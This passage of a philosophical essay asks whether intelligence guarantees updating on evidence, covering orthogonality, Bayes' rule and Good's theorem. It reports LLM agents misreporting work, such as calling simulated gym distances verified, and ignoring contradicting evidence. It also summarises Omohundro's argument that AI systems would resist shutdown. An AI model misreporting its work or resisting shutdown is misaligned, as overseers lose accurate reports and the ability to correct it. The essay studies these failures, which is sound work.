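# Whether intelligence guarantees that an agent will update on evidence

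## The question and its terms

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still want only to calculate the decimals of pi. A parallel question about belief is whether an agent that reasons and plans well must also revise its views when the evidence goes against them. If it must, people who build more capable machines will also get machines that correct their own mistakes. Otherwise, a very capable machine could pursue a good goal by acting on a false belief, and keep doing so long after the evidence went against that belief.

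### Why beliefs may be less free than goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) pictures intelligence and motivation as perpendicular axes on a graph. Each point represents a logically possible agent, and neither coordinate determines the other. He allows for some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. His thesis concerns only what is possible, and he notes that it does not imply that every combination is easy to build.

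Much depends on what Bostrom means by intelligence. His definition is deliberately narrow, something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". One of his examples comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on that day over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man can still forecast and plan as well as anyone and knows exactly how much the agony will hurt.

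In a variant of the case, the man has a strange belief instead of a strange preference. He minds pain on every day of the week, but he is convinced that nothing can hurt on a Tuesday, even after many painful Tuesdays. He books dentist appointments for Tuesdays to avoid pain, and they hurt. His forecasts are bad and his plans fail by his own standard, so on Bostrom's definition he is less intelligent, at least about Tuesdays. The puzzle is that prediction is part of the definition and seems to require learning from what happens, so beliefs may not be free to vary in the way that goals are.

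Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry defending Bostrom's thesis in an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, considers the objection that if some possible minds want only paperclips, the same reasoning shows that some brilliant minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. It replies that most of the arguments that goals can vary freely have no counterpart for beliefs. A ranking of outcomes is not a feature of the physical world, so a designer can change it without changing the machinery that predicts the world. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green but might be blue also has a reason to look at a sensor and revise its belief, whereas an agent that wants paperclips has no such reason to let a sensor reading change its goal, since the change would not lead to more paperclips. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay that attacks the strong version of orthogonality even for goals, also says that the thesis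 would be hard to defend if someone applied it to beliefs.

They agree about a tendency, though, and a tendency allows exceptions. Bostrom himself remarks that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. Skill at prediction combines performance across many subjects, so a system might predict superbly on nearly all of them and still fail to update one belief on evidence.

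Intelligence is better defined here as capability, meaning how well a system achieves goals across tasks, whatever the goals are. An observer can measure capability by results, without knowing how the system treats evidence. If the definition of intelligence included responding to evidence, the answer to the question would be yes by definition, and we would learn nothing about machines. Arbital makes a similar objection about goals, arguing that a definition of "intelligent" that excludes paperclip maximisers leaves their power unchanged. Responsiveness to evidence is therefore treated as a separate property, which an agent has if its beliefs and actions change when the relevant evidence changes, and by about the right amount.

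### How far a belief should move

Probability theory gives "about the right amount" an exact meaning. Updating is changing one's degree of belief in a claim because of evidence. The degree of belief beforehand is the prior, and the degree of belief afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse with odds of 7 to 5, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), has a 7/12 chance of winning. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

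$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above one raises the belief, a ratio below one lowers it, and a ratio of exactly one leaves it alone. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of H given E is P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), the probability of not-H given E has the same form, and when one divides the first by the second the term P(E) cancels. Nobody needs to know how surprising the evidence was overall. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives the usual name for the whole step, a "Bayesian update".

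Suppose a technician is 95% sure that a pump is working. Her odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. She then gets a pressure reading that is ten times more likely if the pump has failed than if it is working. The likelihood ratio for "the pump works" is one tenth, so her odds drop to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 1.9/2.9, or about 66%. A second reading of the same strength lowers the odds to 0.19 to 1 and the probability to about 16%.

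After one strong piece of contrary evidence, the technician should still think that the pump probably works, so it would be wrong to call her stubborn for keeping that opinion. The two readings were equally strong, but the first should change her confidence by 29 percentage points and the second by 50. Percentage points are therefore a poor measure of how responsive someone is to evidence. The right measure compares the odds before and after each reading.

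Multiplying the likelihood ratios in the second step requires the observations to be independent of each other, given each hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. If both readings come from one gauge that may be broken, the second adds less than the first. If the second is only a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and she should stay at 66%. The ratio also depends on background assumptions, such as how the gauge behaves when a pump fails. This matters for the wider question because a person who does not want to believe that the pump has failed can decide that the gauge is faulty, and sometimes it is.

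Bayes' rule determines how far to move on the evidence, but not where to start. If the technician had started at 99.9999%, her odds would have been about a million to one, and after both readings they would still be about ten thousand to one. If she had started at exactly 100%, no evidence could ever move her. A prior is misspecified if it gives no weight, or far too little, to the truth. An agent with such a prior can follow Bayes' rule exactly and stay wrong for a very long time.

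### What "good reasoning" runs together

Someone who praises the technician's reasoning might mean any of four things. The technician can interpret the gauge, in that she could explain in a classroom what low pressure implies. She uses that ability on the night the gauge reads low. She states the resulting belief by writing in the log that the pump has probably failed. She acts on that belief by shutting the pump down. A person or a language model can do some of these things without doing the others.

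The gap between ability and use shows up in agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines where errors enter such runs. In 68 runs, the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the mistake showed its effects. Agents acted on the contradiction in 7 of these runs and never mentioned it in 41. In 19, they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. These 19 runs are the clearest evidence of the gap because the agent plainly could read the contradiction, which is uncertain in the 41 silent runs. The sample consists of runs that contained errors, so it cannot show how often agents miss contrary evidence in general, but *AI scientists produce results without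 reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that research agents also often gather a result and then proceed without using it.

Whether an agent states its beliefs depends partly on whether anything prompts it to. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that had only planning moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, and then to further hypotheses and tests, without ever writing down a belief and revising it. Agents given a protocol for recording beliefs did revise them, both up and down, and tied each change to a particular piece of evidence. The agents probably already had the ability to do this and needed prompting to use it. Still, a number that an agent writes down because a form has a box for it is a stated belief, and it may differ from whatever drives the agent's actions.

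*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes an even sharper gap between what agents state and what they do. The experiment used agents built on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The researchers took questions that came with data and removed the evidence that supported the correct answer. In 35% of those runs the agent stated that the data were insufficient to determine the answer, and in 84% of that group it gave the original answer anyway. When the researchers reversed the evidence instead, the agent followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Part of this behavior may have an innocent explanation, since a scientist may reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, and the benchmark still gave credit for the original answer, which rewarded guessing. But in most of the runs where the agent kept the original answer despite reversed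 evidence, it never mentioned a conflict, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate distrust of the data.

What a model states may also differ from what its internal states encode. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated a model's beliefs from its internal representations, estimated its preferences separately, and measured how far its action departed from the one those beliefs and preferences favoured. When the model reasoned before acting, this gap shrank by between 37% and 44% across the three sets of cases. The decoded beliefs became more spread out, so reasoning brought the action closer to the beliefs without making them more certain. The beliefs and preferences are both estimates, and a poor decoder would produce a gap even if the model's action matched its actual beliefs and preferences.

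An agent can also change its actions without changing the belief behind them. In 34 of the runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the agent responded to trouble, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically the new plan changed the next step but kept the belief that had caused the agent to loop, so the loop came back in another form.

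*The Obliqueness Thesis* explains mathematically why an agent's beliefs can't be worked out from its behaviour alone. An agent that maximises expected utility weighs each possible state of the world by its probability times the value of the outcome there. If the probability weight on some of those states is doubled and the value of outcomes in them is halved, every product stays the same, up to a constant factor, so the agent makes the same choices. If the technician leaves the pump running, she may believe that it works, or she may believe that it has failed and not much mind a flood. To show that an agent has failed to update, an experiment has to hold the agent's goal fixed or measure its beliefs in some other way.

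Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true, is a different property from all of these. Suppose it rains on three days in ten in some town, and a forecaster there announces a 30% chance of rain every morning without looking out of the window. She is perfectly calibrated even though she ignores all evidence. A colleague studies the sky, and it rains on 70% of the days when he says 90% and on 20% of the days when he says 10%. He responds to the evidence, but his forecasts are badly calibrated. We test calibration by collecting many statements and counting how many come true, whereas we test responsiveness by changing only the evidence and seeing what the agent then believes and does.

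### Three possible answers

One answer is that agents get better at updating on evidence as they become more capable. *The Obliqueness Thesis* makes a version of this claim. It says that agents of low intelligence have beliefs far from what Bayes' rule requires, that agents of high intelligence have beliefs close to it, and that a mind that stays far from the rule can only become so intelligent. If this is right, the failures above are limited to immature systems and should fade as systems improve, on awkward subjects as well as easy ones.

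The opposite answer is that updating is independent of capability, or "orthogonal" to it, but "orthogonal" is ambiguous. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual arguments about goals show only that a pairing of intelligence and motivation is possible, while many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated", a far stronger claim. The same mistake is easy to make about belief. One brilliant system that ignored evidence would prove that the combination is possible, but showing that capability doesn't help with updating would require measuring many systems and finding no trend.

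The remaining answer is that intelligence and responsiveness to evidence are correlated but separable. More capable systems would respond to evidence better on average, but a particular system could become more capable without becoming more responsive. It could also respond well on most subjects and badly on a few, perhaps those where being right doesn't affect its reward. A good average would then be weak assurance about any single case, and designers would have to test and train for responsiveness directly. Bostrom's definition already makes full independence look unlikely, since a system that learned nothing from evidence could hardly predict anything. The open question is which of the other two answers is right, and that depends on whether the exceptions shrink as capability grows.

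## Why intelligence might not bring responsiveness to evidence

One case for thinking that a very intelligent agent could ignore evidence starts from the range of minds that could exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes it in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). His main target is the hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would have to accept the one true morality, but *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, an essay by another author, points out that he meant the argument to cover mathematics and science too. Applied to evidence and intelligence, it runs as follows:

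1. A mind is a physical system, so its response to a piece of evidence depends on its construction.
2. For any system that changes its belief when it receives the evidence, someone could build a nearly identical system that receives the same evidence and keeps its belief.
3. So every piece of evidence, however strong, would fail to move some possible mind.
4. Some of these unmoved minds are highly capable.
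5. So high capability does not guarantee that an agent updates on evidence.

Yudkowsky argues only for the first three steps. He imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts a persuasive argument. An engineer copies the mind and adds a trapdoor under the transistor, with a little gray man who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The copy breaks no law of physics, and the argument can't prevent the change in output. Yudkowsky also argues that a claim about all minds that a trillion bits can specify has two to the trillionth chances to be false. This is less convincing than the trapdoor example, because some claims are true of every member of a set, however large. For example, the specification of each of these minds would fit on a laptop's hard drive.

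### Rules that evidence cannot repair

The little gray man blocks a single response, but a mind could also differ from ours in the general rule by which it learns. Suppose two agents draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One of them uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of red on the next draw as

$$\frac{R + 1}{R + W + 2}$$

where R and W are the numbers of red and white balls so far. It expects red with probability 5/7. The other agent puts W in the numerator instead of R and arrives at 2/7. Both obey Bayes' rule, and they disagree because they started with different priors about the barrel.

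Sometimes it is sensible to expect the outcome that has been less common so far. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky describes an urn that has yielded three red balls and six white ones. If its maker chose the proportion of red at random, the chance of red on the next draw is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, and the chance is 7/11. An agent therefore can't determine from the draws alone which colour is more likely to come next.

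Yudkowsky then imagines agents that apply the reversed rule to everything. After a thousand sunrises and no failures, Laplace's rule gives the next sunrise a probability of 1001/1002, and the reversed rule gives it 1/1002. When someone asks these agents why they keep a rule that never works, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" They take a long run of failures as a reason to expect success, so they won't abandon the rule however often it fails. They do respond to evidence, but in the wrong direction, because each sunrise makes them think the next one is less likely.

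Lewis Carroll had found a similar difficulty in logic. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles tries to make the Tortoise accept a short argument from Euclid. The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles therefore asks it to accept (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z, so Achilles needs (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, and Achilles has to write down E. Months later he is still writing, with a thousand and one steps in his notebook, and the Tortoise tells him there are several million to come. The dialogue drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi 2017), but philosophers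 of logic now treat it as a classic.

Achilles keeps supplying more premises, but the Tortoise lacks modus ponens, the move from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". A reasoner has to make that move, and a written description of it is only one more premise. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he remarks that a listener who did not already use modus ponens might be out of luck.

Updating has the same structure. The technician with the pump could accept the low reading, its likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule, and still leave her odds unchanged. If a colleague tells her that anyone who accepts all this should lower her odds, she can accept that too and still not lower them. The agent that noted its gym distances were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified behaved a little like the Tortoise. But the Tortoise never draws the inference, while language models draw inferences of that sort all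 the time, so the agent probably had the ability and failed to use it.

Carroll's regress limits how far argument can change a mind, but a programmer could still add the missing rule to the mind's code. Yudkowsky grants that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains with priors as unhelpful as the reversed rule.

He also thinks that a mind whose rules mostly work can repair itself from within. For example, people who leave a religion can notice, while still believing, that their prayers go unanswered. They don't have to discard all their assumptions first and judge the religion from outside. He sees a danger in beliefs that stop people from applying their ordinary reasoning to those beliefs, even though they still have all the abilities of a human brain. Such a person reasons badly about one thing, which is very different from applying a reversed rule to everything.

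### Could such a mind be competent?

The conclusion about intelligence depends on step 4, the claim that some of the unmoved minds are highly capable. That claim looks false for an agent that uses the reversed rule everywhere, because in a regular world such an agent predicts far worse than one that learns nothing. Suppose three forecasters start with no data and then see ten sunrises in a row. The forecaster who uses Laplace's rule gives the whole run a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, which is 1/11. A forecaster who ignores all evidence and announces 50% every night gives it 1/1024. The forecaster who uses the reversed rule gives it 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/11, or about one in forty million.

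Such an agent couldn't plan. To walk to the kitchen, an agent has to expect the floor to hold because floors have held before, but for this one each safe step would make the next look more dangerous. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky anticipates people who call every odd reasoner "by definition" not a mind, and he is right to be unimpressed. The objection to step 4 doesn't need that definition, because the agent can't get to the kitchen whether or not we call it a mind.

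A defender might design the agent to act on the opposite of each forecast. The agent would then walk around normally, but its actions would follow the evidence correctly, and the strange forecasts would be odd labels in a working system.

A better defence of this view is that the designer could do the learning in advance. An agent with an accurate map of a building and no ability to revise it can plan excellent routes until someone moves a wall. So an agent can be competent without updating while the world matches what its designer put in, and a test that covers only those conditions would not reveal the defect. But an agent that can never learn will fail at any task that depends on facts its designer didn't foresee, so its competence stays narrow.

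Failures to update on a particular question are much easier to reconcile with competence. The little gray man changes one response and leaves the rest of the machine working as well as before. An engineer who rejects all the evidence that the Earth is more than ten thousand years old can design sound bridges for her whole career, because bridge design doesn't depend on the Earth's age. If she took a job predicting where oil lies, the same belief would damage her work. How much harm a false belief does depends on how many of the agent's plans rely on it.

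However, a capable mind may need more than one way of rejecting evidence to protect a false belief. If the engineer rejects the evidence from radioactive dating, she may still meet evidence from rock layers or starlight. To keep her belief, she must either find a way to reject each new kind of evidence or seldom encounter the subject. This gives some reason to expect that failures to update on a particular subject become harder to sustain as a mind gets better at connecting what it knows.

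An agent that fails to update on evidence about only one subject can still do great harm. A night guard might be convinced that every alarm in the east wing is a drill. He could be right for ten years and excellent at the rest of his job, and then ignore a fire. His employer could not have foreseen this from his record, because the belief had never caused a problem.

### What the weak and strong readings support

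In its weak form, the claim that capability doesn't bring updating means that a highly capable agent could fail to update on evidence. In its strong form, it means that capability and updating are uncorrelated, or at least that the systems people build are likely to have one without the other.

The trapdoor supports the weak reading for almost any single belief. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a similarly limited claim about goals, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complicated for the agent to handle. He argues that anyone who denies his thesis must claim that there is some goal for which a society would fail to build an efficient agent, even with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to succeed.

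The same question applies to beliefs. Given a million years, the society could surely build a highly intelligent machine that never accepts that whales are mammals, but it is much harder to see how it could build one that never accepts anything it observes. Armstrong excludes only a few goals, but a similar list for beliefs would have to include every belief the agent's planning depends on.

One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which is too demanding for any real computer to run. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal it is given. If a designer replaced its prediction method with the reversed rule, it would stop being good at anything in a world with regular patterns.

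We can't infer from these arguments how often capable systems fail to update. Yudkowsky counts possible descriptions, and nobody builds an AI by picking one at random. Armstrong says that for designers his thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also states the orthogonality thesis as a denial of any guarantee. It concludes only that if most final goals would make power useful to an agent, developers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that their agent won't seek it.

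The weak reading is enough to reject the common inference that a clever system must have taken the evidence into account. A developer relies on this inference when offering high benchmark scores as proof that a system will notice its mistakes. But a developer can't decide how much testing is worth paying for just from knowing that failure is possible. That depends on how often, and on which subjects, systems trained in a given way fail. The claim that further gains in capability won't improve updating at all requires the strong reading.

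*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the complete separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good objection to the strong reading of orthogonality because it concerns how minds come about. It doesn't refute the weak reading, since a combination of intelligence and values that evolution would never produce may still be possible. The objection also gives a reason to doubt that intelligence makes an agent update on evidence about every subject, since an organism that learns what it needs may learn very little about anything else.

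### Whether a clear thinker would care about Tuesdays

The evidence discussed so far has concerned facts about things such as sunrises and pumps. Some philosophers hold that there are also truths about what is worth wanting. If they are right, an agent that responded to every reason would have to revise some of its goals. The standard test case is a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday.

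In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sets up the case so that no false belief could explain the preference. The man knows that he will be the one in pain and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit faults him for preferring the worse of two pains for no reason. A blog post on the passage, *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), attributes the fault to the arbitrary line he draws between Tuesdays and other days.

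Parfit considers the reply that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would have such a desire. A theorist could make this true by definition, by refusing to call anyone with the desire a clear thinker, but he would first have to decide which desires are irrational, which is the point in dispute. He could instead offer it as a prediction about what clear thinkers would want, but Parfit says it is hard to predict whether this is true. The claim that intelligence guarantees updating is also a prediction that needs evidence, unless it is true by definition.

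The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man against the charge of irrationality, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her defence and replies to it. She imagines someone who feels detached from his pain every Tuesday, rather like a monk who can distance himself from the heat of burning coals. This person seems reasonable enough. The paper replies that his Tuesdays really are different, because even in a dungeon without a calendar he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain.

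To remove that difference, the post proposes a choice. The man can have intense suffering on Tuesday, from a machine that may also make him believe it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. He takes the intense suffering if he is truly indifferent to Tuesdays, and choosing the moderate suffering would show that he cared about suffering on Tuesdays all along. The man who takes the intense suffering has no mistaken belief about the calendar or the pain, so more evidence about either would not change his mind, and any truth he has missed is about what is worth wanting.

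Moral realists believe that there are objective truths about right and wrong. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* uses that belief to object to the claim that intelligence puts very little constraint on goals. It argues that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that someone who believes an act is wrong has a strong motive not to do it. A superintelligent agent would therefore probably be moral. The essay accepts that this does not refute the weaker claim that an agent devoted to paperclips is possible. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes the hopeful version of the argument, in which AI systems discover objective moral values and adopt them voluntarily because they are rational agents.

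I think the first premise is the objection's weakest point. Even if more intelligent agents have truer beliefs on average, morality is a likely exception. An agent that wants paperclips will make fewer of them if it is wrong about steel. To predict what people will do, it also needs to know what they consider wrong. But it loses no paperclips by being mistaken about what actually is wrong. The step from belief to motive is also open to doubt, since an agent might believe that an act is wrong and not care. The essay itself notes that some philosophers see no general connection between moral belief and motivation.

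Bostrom grants moral realists, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. He replies that an agent could be flawless at choosing means to its ends and still lack another faculty needed to understand those facts. Even an agent that did understand them might have a standing desire strong enough to override that motivation.

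The reply saves the orthogonality thesis, but only if intelligence in Bostrom's sense is less than full rationality. A fully rational agent might have to give up making paperclips, or start caring about what happens to it on Tuesdays. On this reply, a superintelligent agent could also miss every moral fact, if there are any. Someone who defends orthogonality this way can't also claim that intelligence guarantees true beliefs on every subject.

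An intelligent agent can be wrong about morality only because its predictions and plans work just as well without the moral truth. An engineer who designs bridges can be wrong about the age of the Earth for the same reason. This doesn't apply to a failed pump, because an agent that misses the failure will predict and plan badly.

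## Why a capable agent might correct its own errors

An agent that relies on a pump will plan badly if it doesn't notice that the pump has failed, so it has a practical reason to hold accurate beliefs even if it places no value on truth. Some writers argue that this reason applies to almost every goal, and that a capable enough agent would therefore repair the faults in its own reasoning. If they are right, failures to update on evidence should not last long in a capable agent.

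### Accurate beliefs as a means to other ends

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that AI systems with very different goals will share certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. For example, a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off. Another tendency is to become more rational. A system that can change its own software has a strong reason to improve how it learns, since the improvement will help it for the rest of its existence.

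*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, relies on the expected utility theorem from economics. As Omohundro states it, an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, or else it is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources without gaining anything it values. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy.

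Beliefs can lead an agent into a similar trap. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that a venture will succeed and also 60% confident that it will fail. A bookmaker offers the agent two tickets at $60 each, one that pays $100 if the venture succeeds and one that pays $100 if it fails. The agent considers both prices fair, so it buys both for $120 and is certain to get back only $100.

Omohundro argues that markets and natural selection tend to remove such errors, but only those that some competitor is already exploiting. An AI that could inspect its own structure would also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. It would have an incentive to remove all of them, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

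The argument applies only when inconsistent beliefs harm an agent enough to be worth correcting, which weakens it considerably. An agent that never faces bets designed to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by having them, and it may have better uses for its computing power than correcting them. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, also objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational, partly because real agents can only approximate the ideal. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines the related argument that we should expect advanced AI systems to behave as if they maximised expected utility.

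The argument has a larger gap where evidence is concerned, because an agent could remove every inconsistency from its beliefs and still keep a terrible prior. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit only from an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent. Yudkowsky's imaginary agents expect the sun not to rise because it has always risen before, yet their probabilities are consistent and they obey Bayes' rule. They would lose almost every bet on the sunrise, but each bet would look good to them, and they would never knowingly accept a certain loss.

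Bostrom argues more broadly that many agents will want to improve their own thinking because better thinking helps them achieve their goals. The incentive is greatest for an agent that has open-ended goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. An agent that only has to keep one room at 20 degrees has much less to gain.

A mathematical result supports the link between competence and accurate belief without assuming anything about what an agent wants to improve. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that if an agent performs close enough to the best possible across a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, it must have learned an accurate model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. The paper gives a procedure for recovering an approximation of this model from the agent's choices alone. The approximation improves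 as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings or choose partly at random. The model one can recover from a randomised agent is less accurate, but the agent must still have learned one.

These results suggest that an agent competent at many things is unlikely to be badly wrong about how those things work. But they only concern what the agent has already learned, and don't show that it will keep learning. For example, an agent with an accurate but fixed map of a building would have low regret until someone moved a wall.

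### Why free evidence is worth having

The case for continuing to learn has a mathematical basis, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and a different one given many further facts. If a probability is just a relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the figure that uses more evidence.

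In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the argument in the 1920s but never published it, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related one in 1931.

Suppose a founder is considering a venture that will gain 100 if it succeeds and lose 100 if it fails, and she gives it a 60% chance of success. If she goes ahead at once, her expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. She could instead run a free test first that is right 80% of the time, whether the venture is going to succeed or fail. The probability of a good result is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and she can use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance of success after each result.

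| Test result | Probability of the result | Chance of success afterwards | Expected value of going ahead | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 56% | 86% | +71 | Go ahead |
| Bad | 44% | 27% | −45 | Drop the venture |

If she goes ahead only after a good result, she can expect 0.56 × 71.4, which is 40. The test doubles the value of her position by letting her drop the venture when it would probably fail. She should be willing to pay up to 20 for the test, and go ahead without it if it costs more.

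The general proof compares acting now with acting after a test. Let U(a, s) be the value of taking action a when the world is in state s, and let e stand for a possible result of the test. An agent that acts now can expect

$$\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s) \;=\; \max_a \sum_e P(e) \sum_s P(s \mid e)\,U(a,s)$$

The two sides are equal because the present probability of each state is the average of its probabilities after the various results, weighted by how likely those results are. An agent that waits for the result can expect

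$$\sum_e P(e)\, \max_a \sum_s P(s \mid e)\,U(a,s)$$

An agent that acts now must pick one action to cover every possible result, whereas an agent that waits for the result can pick a different action for each. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes this as comparing the maximum of an average with the average of the maxima, which differ only in where the maximum is taken.

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first. After any result, the agent can still choose the action that was best without the test, so its best choice must be at least as good as that action. Since this holds for every result, it holds for the average. The two quantities are equal only if the original choice remains a best choice after every result that might occur. The founder gains from her test because a bad result would change what she does.

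A weaker test might not change her decision. If the test has probability q of being right, waiting for it is worth 60q − 40(1 − q), or 100q − 40, as long as she follows the result. A perfect test would be worth 40 more than acting at once. A test that is right 60% of the time would add nothing, because a bad result would still leave a 50% chance of success, giving her no reason to drop the venture. For the same reason, an agent that is already sure enough of success may never run the test.

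*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) includes a version of the theorem and notes that it can also be read as a proof that an agent following Bayes' rule will trust a better-informed version of itself. Good also applied his argument to evidence an agent already has. He treated checking one's own records as an observation like any other, so an agent should do it whenever it takes negligible resources. If research agents were ideal in Good's sense, they would not collect results and then leave them unused.

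### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that Good's proof requires the agent to have sensible probabilities now and also to be certain that it will update correctly when the result arrives and then choose the best action. He imagines a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain. The worm would make him respond to any experiment as if it had come out the other way, so he has good reason to refuse free evidence.

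If the founder had such a worm, she would go ahead after bad results and drop the venture after good ones. Her expected return would be 0.44 × −45.5, or −20, which is 40 worse than if she ignored the test.

A milder fault is easier to imagine in a real person or machine. Suppose the founder runs the test but dismisses half of the bad results as mistakes in the test. She still gets 40 from the good results, but she loses 10 on average by going ahead after some of the bad ones, so her expected return falls to 30. If she dismisses every bad result, it falls to 20, the same as if she had not run the test.

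She can even end up worse off than that. If a founder expects to read the result fairly, she will consider the test worth up to 20. If she then pays 15 for it and dismisses any bad result, her expected return is 5, which is less than she would have expected without the test, even though she had good reasons for buying it.

Good's theorem therefore explains why an agent would seek evidence, but not why it would read that evidence fairly, because the theorem assumes fair reading. The founder has an incentive to correct her habit, because doing so would be worth 20 to her each time she faced such a choice, but first she has to discover it. She might do so from her record of past ventures, provided that she doesn't explain away the failures as she did the bad results. Omohundro's self-improving AI has the same difficulty. It must use its present judgement to decide which of its beliefs are faulty,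 and a false belief that it holds firmly won't look faulty.

Good's proof also requires that gathering the evidence use up nothing that matters, including time and effort, and that the test not spoil the thing it tests. Skyrms recalls a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it early to check that it is dry.

Looking can also change how other people behave. If opponents see a card player peek at a card, they may play differently against him. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails when an agent's actions alter the probabilities of the states it is trying to learn about, and that extra information can then lower expected utility. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves that the guarantee still holds when a decision maker learns from uncertain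 information.

Finally, the agent must not care about its beliefs for their own sake. Schwarz gives the example of someone who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and prefers the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary would reveal the villain and ruin the novel, so this person is right not to read it.

The founder might similarly value her own confidence. Suppose that believing in the venture is worth 50 to her, apart from any money, and that a bad result would take the belief away. The test improves her financial prospects by 20, but it has a 44% chance of destroying the belief, an expected loss of 22. She would refuse the test even if it were free, and by her own values she would be right. An AI that had learned to value a high confidence score for its own sake could have the same reason to avoid contrary evidence, even though the evidence would help it with all its other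 goals.

### Whether a dangerous system would notice its own overconfidence

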